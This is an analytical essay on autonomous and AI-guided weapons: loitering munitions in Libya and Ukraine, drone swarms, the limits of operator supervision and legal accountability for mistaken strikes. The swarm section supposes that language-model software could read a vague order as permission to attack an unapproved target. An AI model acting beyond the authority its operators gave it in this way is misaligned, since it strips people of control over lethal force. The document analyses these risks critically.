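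Bode and Watts conclude that the munitions they studied appear to have a latent ability to select and strike targets without approval. Much of their evidence comes from advertising, which they acknowledge they couldn't verify. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate autonomy to customers and to play it down to critics. STM's descriptions of the Kargu-2 shifted from promoting its autonomy to playing it down after a United Nations report on Libya.

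### What happened in Libya?

In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's Turkish-backed Government of National Accord began an offensive against General Khalifa Haftar's army. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Many news organisations presented this as the first time an autonomous weapon had attacked people.

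The report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, since it lists the munition among Turkey's violations of the arms embargo, but much weaker evidence that a Kargu-2 selected a human target. The few sentences that make this claim, in a 548-page document, don't describe a particular strike, state which mode any munition was in, or report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The word "or" also leaves it unclear which weapon attacked which convoy. The report mentions "significant casualties", but the sentence appears to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems.

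Even the statement about connectivity could mean two things. STM's 2018 promotional video showed that an operator could enter coordinates for the Kargu-2 to fly to. A munition used this way needs no data link, but a person has still chosen the target. The word "find" suggests the panel meant that the munition searched for targets itself.

STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, denied this, saying the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". But before the report, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and Bode and Watts think the company changed how it described the drone rather than how the drone worked. The earlier advertising undermines STM's denial, but it shows only what the Kargu-2 could do. The munition's settings or recorded video would be much better evidence of what it did.

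### Why jamming led to onboard guidance

The war in Ukraine has produced much better evidence. Both sides rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive drones that a pilot steers by live video, and both jam the radio signals between pilot and drone. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew them for six months from late 2024, left disillusioned, partly because jamming worked so well.

Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that automatic guidance has since largely solved this problem. Ukraine began adding automatic guidance to FPV drones on a large scale in 2025, and by spring 2026 was using similar guidance on longer-range drones to attack supply convoys.

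Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes footage in which the video link drops several times as the drone approaches. An on-screen message shows that the drone is awaiting confirmation of a target. After it locks on, the word "Aim" changes to "Attacking" and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself.

Once a pilot has chosen a target, a drone's software can complete the attack even if the link to the pilot fails. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, which retells a New York Times report, describes how jamming stopped two drones sent to hit a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses near the occupied village of Borysivka. A pilot called Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a company run by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Lipa selected a building as the target and pressed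 a button, and the link failed as the drone closed in. The software completed the attack and the Bumblebee hit the building, though it was unclear whether it hit anyone inside.

In the best-known measurement, one Ukrainian brigade's hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent with a guidance module costing about $70, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). At those rates, a unit needs an average of five drones for each hit without the module and 1.25 with it. The data are preliminary, and they don't show whether the two sets of attacks involved equally skilled pilots and equally difficult targets. The module's maker, The Fourth Law, claims two to five times as many successful missions.

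A hit rate measures whether the drone reached the object the pilot marked, not whether the pilot marked the right one. Suppose pilots make 100 attacks and choose the wrong vehicle in ten of them. Raising the hit rate from 20 to 80 per cent increases the number of correct vehicles struck from 18 to 72, and the number of wrong ones from two to eight. The share of mistakes is the same, but each mistake is four times as likely to end in a hit, which may kill someone. On the other hand, 20 drones miss instead of 80, so fewer explosives fall in places nobody chose.

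Some units were less impressed with AI targeting. A drone operator called Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. An industry executive, Vitaliy Goncharuk, said Russia had done better by connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, so the pilot can keep control until impact. Jamming is a strong reason for onboard autonomy, particularly for a drone flying 200 kilometres, which can't easily trail a cable. At short range, armed forces can use cable instead.

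### Drones that select their own targets

The Hornet, another drone from Schmidt's company, can fly more than 200 kilometres. According to a defence source, Ukraine used over 10,000 of them against targets inside Russia in three months, and most of their strikes involved AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). In his account, the drones select their own targets within a class, on a scale far beyond anything alleged in Libya.

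However, RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, says such drones home in on their targets "semi-autonomously". It is unclear from these accounts how often an operator confirms the target before a Hornet dives. Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this range on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, but judging the drones' accuracy would also require the number launched and the number of civilian vehicles they hit.

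*Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports an earlier test near Bakhmut in about 2024, described by the Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi. He said the drones entered a set area, lost contact with their operators, then searched for and attacked targets. Developers later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. This is stronger evidence than the UN report because someone involved in developing drones described how the test worked. But finding dead soldiers afterwards doesn't show what else the drones attacked, or whether they spared people they shouldn't have attacked.

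The most detailed evidence comes from a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, which The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) dates to 6 July 2026. A small fixed-wing drone called a Molniya killed three civilians. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators launched the drone towards a petrol station and its software selected the final aim point. The drone flew with about five others, and Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio traffic from any of them. The Russians had not encrypted the drone's computer, so investigators could read the code that listed the types of object it was trained to attack, including propane tanks.

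Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, although people had already picked the petrol station, which left the software much less choice than that phrase suggests. Before reaching its aim point, the drone failed to clear a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A perfect detector wouldn't have saved them, because the immediate cause was a flying error and people had decided to attack a petrol station in a city.

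El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons used without human involvement, while some experts consider such weapons safer. The Zaporizhzhia attack shows that autonomous targeting in this war extends to objects civilians use every day, though it doesn't settle that dispute. Zaporizhzhia's defenders now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

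### Forty square kilometres or two

A person can still set limits on a drone that selects its own targets. According to Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a Swedish drone picked and bombed a target in 2026 using a map that a person had drawn. A boundary like this is a form of control because a smaller area contains fewer things that the software could mistake for a target.

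Suppose a munition is searching for a missile launcher. Each square kilometre contains three civilian vehicles that look like one, and the software wrongly reports 1 per cent of them as launchers. A search of 40 square kilometres covers 120 of these vehicles, so the expected number of false alarms is 120 × 0.01, or 1.2. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 per cent. A search of two square kilometres covers only six of the vehicles, and the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

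A false alarm is most dangerous if the munition attacks the first object it identifies as a target. Suppose the area also contains one real launcher, the software has a 90 per cent chance of recognising it, and the munition comes across the vehicles in random order.

| | 40 square kilometres | 2 square kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Similar civilian vehicles | 120 | 6 |
| Expected false alarms in a full search | 1.2 | 0.06 |
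| Chance of at least one in a full search | 70% | 6% |
| Chance that the munition attacks the launcher | 52% | 87% |
| Chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle | 45% | 3% |

In the larger area, the munition is almost as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as the launcher, even though the software is identical. The smaller area protects civilians and makes the weapon more effective, but only if the launcher is there. The commander therefore needs better intelligence before launch. A commander who doesn't know which valley the launcher is in has a strong military reason to draw a bigger boundary.

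These figures assume that the munition checks each vehicle once, that traffic is evenly spread, and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. But the software might confuse one model of milk tanker with a launcher every time. False alarms would then cluster around dairies, and a small search area near one could be more dangerous than a large area elsewhere. If snow raised the error rate to 5 per cent, the chance of a false alarm in the small area would rise from 6 per cent to about 26 per cent.

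Time limits matter because vehicles move, so even a small search area gives little protection if the munition can circle over it all day. Suppose 30 more similar vehicles drive through the two-square-kilometre area every hour. In ten minutes the munition would scan 11 vehicles, with about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. In an hour it would scan 36, and the chance would be 30 per cent. If it could circle for nine hours, like a Harpy, it would scan 276, and the chance would be 94 per cent.

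Area and time limits reduce the number of objects that the software can misidentify. They don't prevent crashes on the way to the area, and they can't make a bad choice of target acceptable. Neither limit would have prevented the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone was heading for a single petrol station.

### What can a commander know at launch?

With a self-selecting munition, the commander can know the target class, the boundary, the time limit, the warhead size and how the software performed in tests, but not which object it will attack, exactly where or when, or who will be nearby. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, adds that AI can make it harder to understand what might trigger an attack.

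SIPRI (2020), a Swedish peace research institute that studied the problem with the Red Cross, describes this as greater distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. For example, a munition flying at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour needs more than an hour and a half to reach an area 160 kilometres away, so anything the commander knew about traffic there is at least that old when the search begins. One expert told UNN (*Without GPS and constant communication*) that a drone left to fly 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong and endanger civilians or friendly troops. The expert thought drones would still need operators for some time, if only to guide them to the right area before they start searching.

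Uncertainty about where a loitering munition will strike makes proportionality particularly difficult to assess. Staff planning a strike on one building can estimate how many civilians are inside and next door, but if a munition might attack any launcher in 40 square kilometres, an average for the whole area would be misleading. If nine-tenths of the area is empty farmland and the rest is a town, the average expected harm could be low even though an attack in the town would kill dozens of people.

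A stricter test is whether an attack on this type of target would be acceptable anywhere inside the boundary, at any time before the time limit expires. The commander should exclude a town if an attack there would be unacceptable, and should set the time limit to expire before a roadside market opens if an attack at that hour would be. The commander also has to consider mistakes, because the munition may attack a fuel tanker instead of a launcher.

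Very few self-selecting munitions could pass this test in a city, where the acceptable places and times change from street to street and minute to minute. Bode and Watts want governments to keep loitering munitions that work as autonomous weapons out of populated areas. A commander might know enough to pass the test at sea, or in an evacuated area if the civilians really have left.

A working communications link makes the test easier because the commander can leave some of these questions until the munition has found a possible target. But an armed force that adds onboard target selection because of jamming should expect to lose the link over the target, where the enemy has most reason to jam it. The commander should therefore set the search boundary and time limit as if nobody will be able to call the munition back.

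## How do drone swarms change who selects the target?

A self-selecting loitering munition attacks what its own sensors have found. Drones in a swarm share detections and divide tasks, so one drone may identify a truck and another may attack it. A person can still choose the truck and let the swarm's software decide which drone attacks it. But if people approve only a goal and an area, the software chooses the targets.

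### When many drones are a swarm

*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a report from the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, defines a swarm as robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Two cooperating drones could be a swarm by this definition, but the 1,218 drones that drew pictures in the sky at the 2018 Winter Olympics were not, because an outside computer controlled where each one flew. If a member of a swarm fails, another can take over its task, whereas a failed light-show drone leaves a gap in the picture.

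RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* argues that most of today's "swarms" are really one operator directing many vehicles. In 2025, Ukraine sent 117 partly autonomous drones against Russian bombers in Operation Spiderweb, which the paper calls only "swarm-like".

### Three ways to divide the targets

Suppose 30 drones search a valley and find five possible missile launchers. Under central assignment, one computer collects the detections and sends each drone a task, perhaps using a formula like the one that matches weapons to targets. A person can see all five candidates in one place and remove one before any drone receives its task. In the designs Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, the computer is aboard one of the drones, and the enemy can cripple the swarm by destroying it. Designers can name a successor, such as the drone with the lowest tail number,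 but the operator must then be able to communicate with that drone.

In a bidding system, the software announces a task, such as attacking the launcher at a crossroads, and each drone calculates how well it could do it. Suppose the nearest drone has no warhead, so it doesn't bid. The next has a warhead but a nearly flat battery, so it bids low. A third is farther away but fully charged, and it wins. A person can approve each task before the bidding starts. After that, it matters little which drone wins, as long as the bidders carry similar warheads and can recognise the launcher equally well.

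*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a swarm system built by the defence company Northrop Grumman and reports a test in which vehicles bid for tasks without a central auctioneer. A vehicle out of direct contact with its operator could still take on tasks through its neighbours. This keeps a mission going despite jamming, but an order to cancel a task has to travel through the same neighbours.

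Under local rules, each drone reacts only to what it senses nearby. It might keep its distance from other drones, move towards unsearched ground, and attack the nearest launcher that no neighbouring drone is attacking. There may be no list of the five targets for a person to check. The operator can set the rules and the boundary before launch, and may be able to change them later. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a search system, tried in field tests, in which the user marks regions of interest on a tablet and the swarm manages its own coverage.

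Ekelhof and Persi Paoli find that swarms without a central controller generally survive damage and jamming better, but that operators have less influence over them. An armed force that expects jamming therefore has a reason to choose a swarm that is harder to supervise. It can avoid part of this problem by having drones fly and search by local rules but send every proposed target to a person. In CODE, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, drones recommended actions that a supervisor could approve, reject, or send back for more data.

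### What does the operator still decide?

When the U.S. Air Force tested a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. They had to learn to plan for a box of airspace instead, because the drones worked out their own paths in the air.

An order to an armed swarm might contain a goal (destroy missile launchers), an area (the valley north of the river), a target class (trucks carrying launch tubes) and limits (stop at six o'clock, stay 300 metres from the village, make no more than four attacks). The operator sets these terms but does not choose which individual trucks to strike. The commander should test the area and the deadline in the same way as for a single munition. The limit on the number of attacks matters more for a swarm, because 30 drones can repeat a mistake before anyone has seen the first explosion.

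The wording of the goal can also leave the target class unspecified. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill". Swarms could follow simpler orders, such as to look for red things in area B, if programmers had defined "red thing" beforehand. Davidovic points out that newer software is meant to accept orders in ordinary language, probably through language-model agents. But an order to "secure the crossroads" doesn't specify whether to attack an approaching car. If the software treats the order as permission to attack the car, it has added a target class that the operator never approved.

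### How many drones can one person supervise?

According to RUSI, a 2007 study predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even if they were perfectly autonomous. In November 2021, a single operator ran 174 at once during the final exercise of OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities. The exercise took place at Fort Campbell, in a mock town with about 45 buildings.

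The operator did not steer the vehicles. To start one mission, the operator drew 14 shapes and markers on a map, such as search areas and routes, and chose nine ready-made tactics to apply to them. The figure of 174 describes one person at the controls, but that person had a team in support. A commander decided what to do next, an engineer monitored the vehicles' condition, and a field operations officer, eight or nine support staff and a network engineer kept everything running.

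A second team in the same exercise estimated its swarm commander's workload. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that the commander completed the missions with 100 robots, although the estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold. Adams said in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that the overload lasted only a few minutes at a time. The article compares the commander to a quarterback choosing plays.

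These results show that one person can direct a large swarm, but they don't show that the person can check its targets. The targets at Fort Campbell were printed tags, and the weapons were simulated. Once a vehicle was close enough to read the inner part of a tag, the tag identified the target as hostile, friendly or harmless, so the exercise left out most of the difficulty of positive identification. Even so, navigation errors often stopped the ground vehicles from engaging anything.

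In one run, 100 of Northrop Grumman's vehicles detected 600 tagged objects in about 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. A person who spent 20 seconds on each, as officers reportedly did with Lavender's selections, would have needed 200 minutes to check them all. If an operator were overloaded for three minutes, the swarm would detect 90 objects in that time. Not every object would be a possible target, but an operator who had to run the swarm and approve targets would soon fall behind.

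Newer experiments give no fixed limit either. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but people did worse after a jump of eight or more. Reinforcements could cause such a jump just when an operator is busiest. Software could easily report a missing drone, though, and Hunt and colleagues expect operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling unexpected problems.

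Recent military trials have been much smaller than OFFSET. British forces spent eight weeks testing eight drones as a group, and in June 2026 British, American and Australian troops used up to six at a time to scan assigned areas, according to Mediafax's *Noul război*. Chip.pl's *Jeden operator i 35 latających kolosów. Gamera chce zastąpić legendarne wojskowe uzbrojenie* (2026) reports that the American manufacturer Swarm Aero says one person could manage 35 of its Gamera drones, each with a 22-metre wingspan and room for large missiles. One operator used the company's software to coordinate several kinds of aircraft and boats in a U.S. Navy exercise, but the exercise did not test control of 35 armed aircraft.

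### Who approved the strikes?

Israel reported a swarm strike during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. It is unclear whether a person approved each target.

The evidence from Ukraine is better. Some units there use software from the company Swarmer to link drones of different types. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* reports that one officer's unit had used it more than a hundred times by September 2025, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight together, and the company had tested 25 together. In a standard attack, one drone scouts and two carry small bombs to a Russian trench. The drones can set the order of attack themselves and adjust if a battery runs low, according to *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*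 (Cherevko, 2025).

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 82,000 combat missions that Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) reports for Swarmer's system. RUSI says that Ukraine hasn't used swarms "on any meaningful scale". The 82,000 may include every flight that used the software, whether or not the drones cooperated. The savings in staff are also modest so far. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter, reports that a standard mission needs three people instead of nine, but a typical swarm has three drones, so that is still one person per drone.

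Swarmer says its software suggests the best way to reach a target, but a human "still makes the final decision to strike", according to Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm*. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes an operator who marks the area to attack and drones that then determine the timing and method. An operator who marks a single trench has chosen the target, but one who marks a whole village has chosen very little. The trench attacks fit Swarmer's account, but the word "area" could mean either a trench or a village.

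An operator who approves a swarm's attack may also be unable to stop it. In its account of Swarmer's approach, Ukraine's Arms Monitor says that a person can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible", so designers have to prepare the software for failures. A person would then be in the loop only when approving the attack.

Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One that the drones can also send back visual confirmation of the damage, but this does not verify the target's identity if the drones use the same detector that found the target.

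The Chinese examples in Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's report are demonstrations from 2017 to 2019, so nobody had to approve a strike on an enemy. One company flew 1,108 drones in a light show, and another, Zhuhai Ziyan, said its armed helicopter drones could make coordinated strikes. State media showed 56 uncrewed boats avoiding obstacles and forming shapes. The boats are the best evidence of cooperation, but their demonstration doesn't show how a swarm would choose targets or whether a person would approve them.

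The Pentagon is offering $100 million in prizes for software that would let any service member direct mixed groups of vehicles in plain language, without piloting each one, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). The stages get progressively harder, and contestants who fail one drop out. SpaceX and xAI entered, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*. The Pentagon announced in November that it was developing such software, according to *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

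In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. The announcement doesn't require a person to approve each target, and someone who understands what a swarm is doing may still not have time to stop it.

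### One wrong drone or thirty

Suppose each of 30 drones makes one attack and has a 2 per cent chance of attacking the wrong object. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent.

Now suppose all 30 drones run the same detector, which mistakes milk tankers for launchers in fresh snow, and 2 per cent of missions meet fresh snow. On those missions all 30 drones attack tankers, while nothing goes wrong on the other 98 per cent.

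| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one wrong attack | 45% | 2% |
| Chance that all 30 are wrong | Practically zero | 2% |
| Average number of wrong attacks per mission | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one wrong attack if two of three drones must agree on each target | 3.5% | 2% |

The average number of wrong attacks is the same in both cases, but comparing the drones' answers helps only against independent errors. If errors are independent, having three drones examine each target and requiring two to agree cuts the chance of any wrong attack from 45 per cent to 3.5 per cent. With the shared flaw, the chance stays at 2 per cent because every drone gives the same wrong answer. An operator who sees three matching reports may even become more confident in it.

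Sharing detections can also spread one drone's error to others. Suppose drone A mistakes a tanker for a launcher and tells B and C, which both pass the report on to D. Unless each report identifies the sensor that produced it, D's software may count three sightings when only A has looked at the tanker.

One remedy is to give some drones a different kind of sensor or a separately trained detector. Another is to attack in batches. If the operator sends three drones first and checks the original video of what they hit before releasing the other 27, the snow flaw causes three wrong attacks instead of 30, and the average falls from 0.6 to 0.06. But the commander gives up the surprise and weight of a single large attack. That may be acceptable against trucks on a road, but it doesn't work for a swarm meant to overwhelm air defences, which can shoot down three drones far more easily than 30.

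### Why swarms are hard to test

A swarm can go wrong even if every drone in it works as designed, so testing each drone alone may not reveal the problem. Suppose each drone follows two rules: attack your assigned target, and take over the target of any drone that has been silent for 30 seconds. One drone flies behind a hill on its way to a launcher and loses contact. Another takes over its target, and both attack. The second may arrive when people have come to help the wounded.

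Cancelling an attack can fail in the same way. If the operator calls off the strike while the first drone is behind the hill, that drone doesn't receive the order. When it regains contact, its outdated list could put the target back on the other drones' lists, unless the software gives cancellations priority.

Researchers call group behaviour emergent when it arises from interactions between individual drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found that experts disagree about whether it is predictable, and they found no general method for working out what a group will do from the rules its members follow. Testing every case quickly becomes impossible as drones are added. Three drones have three radio links between them. Each link can work or fail, so there are eight combinations to test. Eight drones have 28 links and about 268 million combinations, without accounting for terrain, targets or the enemy.

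Simulation helps because a computer can run thousands of missions and break the links at random. This would probably reveal the conflict over the silent drone. But a simulation can reveal only problems that its builders have included. Northrop Grumman's simulation ran the vehicles' real software, but one computer could handle only about ten vehicles. A simpler version ran more than 100 by replacing that software with rough imitations. It therefore left out the software that failed most in the field, where most failed tasks resulted from vehicles not knowing where they were or how to get past obstacles, and other vehicles had to take over the work.

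Trials with real drones in a closed area test the real radios and sensors in real weather, but usually with far fewer drones. *Towards applied swarm robotics* says that swarm research has relied mostly on simulations and on small robots with limited sensors and computing power. Success with eight drones, as in the British trial, is weak evidence that 30 would work. The trial also has to match the intended use. Mediafax reports that in an American exercise in September, some of Lockheed Martin's defensive drones briefly lost their connection and the formation carried on. That is reassuring for a barrier against enemy drones, but in an attack the operator may need to prevent drones from carrying on without contact.

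Small trials and simulations are more useful together. Testers can use small trials to measure how often links fail and detectors err, then put those rates into a simulation and use it to predict the results of the next, slightly larger trial. If the prediction is wrong, they have a reason not to add more drones yet.

Even a large trial reveals little about shared flaws. If each drone had an independent 2 per cent chance of making a wrong attack, five missions by 30 drones would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Testers would need 149 missions in varied conditions to have the same chance of seeing the snow flaw, because all 30 drones succeed or fail together and each mission counts as only one test. Testing in snow would be much quicker, but someone would first have to suspect that snow was the problem. New software can bring new flaws, and the Northrop Grumman team could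 update 50 vehicles in 5 to 15 minutes.

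## Who is accountable for an unlawful or mistaken strike?

Suppose a swarm attacks 30 milk tankers because nobody tested it in snow. Prosecutors could charge individuals for their own crimes, or a commander for failing to control subordinates. The victims' country could demand reparation from the state that launched the swarm, and the drivers' families could sue the company that built the detector. Each of these four kinds of accountability requires different proof.

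| Kind | What someone must prove | Where automation makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt of individuals | The person took part in an unlawful attack with intent or knowledge or, in some courts, recklessly | Each person saw part of the evidence and believed the label on the screen |
| Command responsibility | The commander had effective control over people who committed crimes, knew or should have known about them, and failed to prevent or punish them | A machine can't commit a crime, so there may be no crime to prevent or punish |
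| Responsibility of the state | The attack is attributable to the state and broke an international obligation | Nobody may know which warnings the software displayed or which checks staff skipped |
| Liability of manufacturers | A defect in the product, or a missing warning, caused the harm | The supplier can blame the data or the way the military used the product |

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) defines war crimes as serious violations of the laws of war that individuals commit deliberately or recklessly. A reckless officer knows of a substantial risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent one misses a risk they should have noticed. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, which most lawyers take to exclude recklessness, so it could acquit a reckless officer whom another court would convict. American military law can also punish negligent dereliction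 of duty, a much lesser offence.

A commander who orders an unlawful attack can be guilty of taking part in it. Command responsibility applies to commanders who fail to act despite having effective control, which is the real ability to prevent subordinates' crimes or punish them afterwards.

A state can usually be held responsible for an unlawful strike without proof of a guilty mind. It is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers disobey orders, so a strike is easy to attribute to the state whether a person or a program chose the target. Proving that the strike broke the law is harder, because the duty to take precautions extends only to what is feasible. A state that did everything feasible may owe nothing even if its weapon killed civilians.

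Relatives of the people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 tried to use the fourth kind. They sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis, the combat system on the USS Vincennes. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars claims that arise from combat, and extended this protection to the companies. The court therefore never had to decide whether Aegis was defective. American suppliers have a separate defence if the government approved a precise design, the product matched it, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about.

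### One tanker, four contributions

Suppose software labels a fuel tanker parked outside a roadside café as a missile launcher. An analyst confirms the label in three minutes without opening the original video. An officer approves the strike a minute later, and the missile kills the driver and five customers. A commander had told the analyst and the officer to process 1,000 targets a day. The software's supplier knew from its own tests that the detector confuses tankers with launchers in snow.

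| Who | Possible accountability | Fact that could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Criminal guilt if reckless, otherwise perhaps discipline | Whether the analyst suspected that it was a tanker |
| Supplier | Liability for a defect or a missing warning | Whether it told the military about the snow tests |
| Approving officer | Criminal guilt if reckless, otherwise perhaps discipline | Whether a warning appeared, and whether there was time to read it |
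| Commander | Criminal guilt for the order, or command responsibility for subordinates' crimes | Whether anyone had reported that staff couldn't check targets at that pace |
| State | Reparation | Whether checking the video was feasible |

On these facts, probably nobody committed a war crime, because the analyst and the officer both believed the vehicle was a launcher. The state would still find it very hard to defend itself, because its staff had the video and could have watched it.

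Small changes to the facts would change who is accountable. If the officer saw the words "identity unconfirmed" and approved the strike to save time, that would be evidence of recklessness. If the commander then learned that officers routinely ignored such warnings but did nothing to stop it, command responsibility could apply too. If the supplier had told the commander about the snow tests, the supplier would be less liable and the commander more so. A written warning is therefore useful even if nobody acts on it, because it proves who knew about the danger.

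### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that automation could leave nobody who deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias set out the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004):

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know what it would do and control it.
2. An ordinary machine follows its maker's design, so the maker answers for a bad design and the operator for misuse.
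3. A machine that learns during use develops rules that nobody wrote.
4. Its maker and operator can then no longer fully predict or control it.
5. It is therefore unfair to blame either of them for what it has learned to do.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and considers who could be responsible. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could make such choices, and the more autonomous it is, the less they control it. Blaming the commander seems unfair if the aircraft really chose its own target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths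 in it, so armed forces shouldn't deploy such weapons.

The argument fits some systems much better than others. Engineers had set Patriot's rules for recognising missiles long before 2003, and people could have read them and seen that they were too broad. An agent that remembers past missions and changes its own standard of evidence is closer to what Matthias had in mind.

A common reply is that commanders are accountable for deploying a system they can't predict. They can foresee that a munition may hit the wrong vehicle even if they don't know which vehicle it will hit. The munition in the earlier example, which searched 40 square kilometres, had a 45 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. A commander who knew that figure and launched anyway could hardly blame the software. But the reply is less convincing if the weapon passed thorough tests and then failed in a way that nobody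 had suspected, because convicting a commander who took a reasonable risk would punish them for bad luck.

Others reply that the state remains liable in any case. A strike can nearly always be attributed to the state, so victims can claim against it without identifying the guilty individual. This doesn't help them if the state took every feasible precaution, or if no court can make it pay. State liability also doesn't answer Sparrow's moral question, because the taxpayers who fund a payment didn't choose the target.

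The accountability gap also exists without autonomous weapons. People made every important decision in the 2021 Kabul strike, yet the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Banning autonomous weapons would therefore not guarantee that someone answers for each mistaken strike. But the existing gap is a poor reason to accept a larger one. Automation could widen it by increasing the number of strikes and letting each person involved blame the software.

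Automation can also make responsibility easier to establish. The Aegis system recorded the Iranian airliner climbing, so the inquiry could correct sailors who remembered it descending. Sparrow's conclusion that nobody can fairly be held responsible is too sweeping for a weapon whose limits the commander knows and sets, but it is more persuasive when nobody can usefully test the weapon's behaviour beforehand.

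### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

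One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators.

After the second Patriot accident of 2003, an army board recommended a reprimand even though the crew had done what they were trained to do. Such a reprimand can make a case look closed before anyone has examined the training, the equipment or the orders.

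Some operators are rightly blamed. The gunship's commander at Kunduz could see that nobody was attacking the Afghan convoy. A fair inquiry would ask whether the operator had the time, information and authority to act differently. In the tanker example, the approving officer had one minute. If the officer had asked for more time and the commander had refused, most of the blame should move to the commander.

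### War torts

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that a state using an autonomous weapon should have to pay for any serious violation of the laws of war the weapon causes, regardless of fault. Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could cause such a violation without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so no one would be guilty of a crime. The proposal draws on tort law, which lets victims claim compensation for a wrong without proving a crime. In a 2022 article, Crootof extended the idea to other weapons and to lawful attacks that harm civilians.

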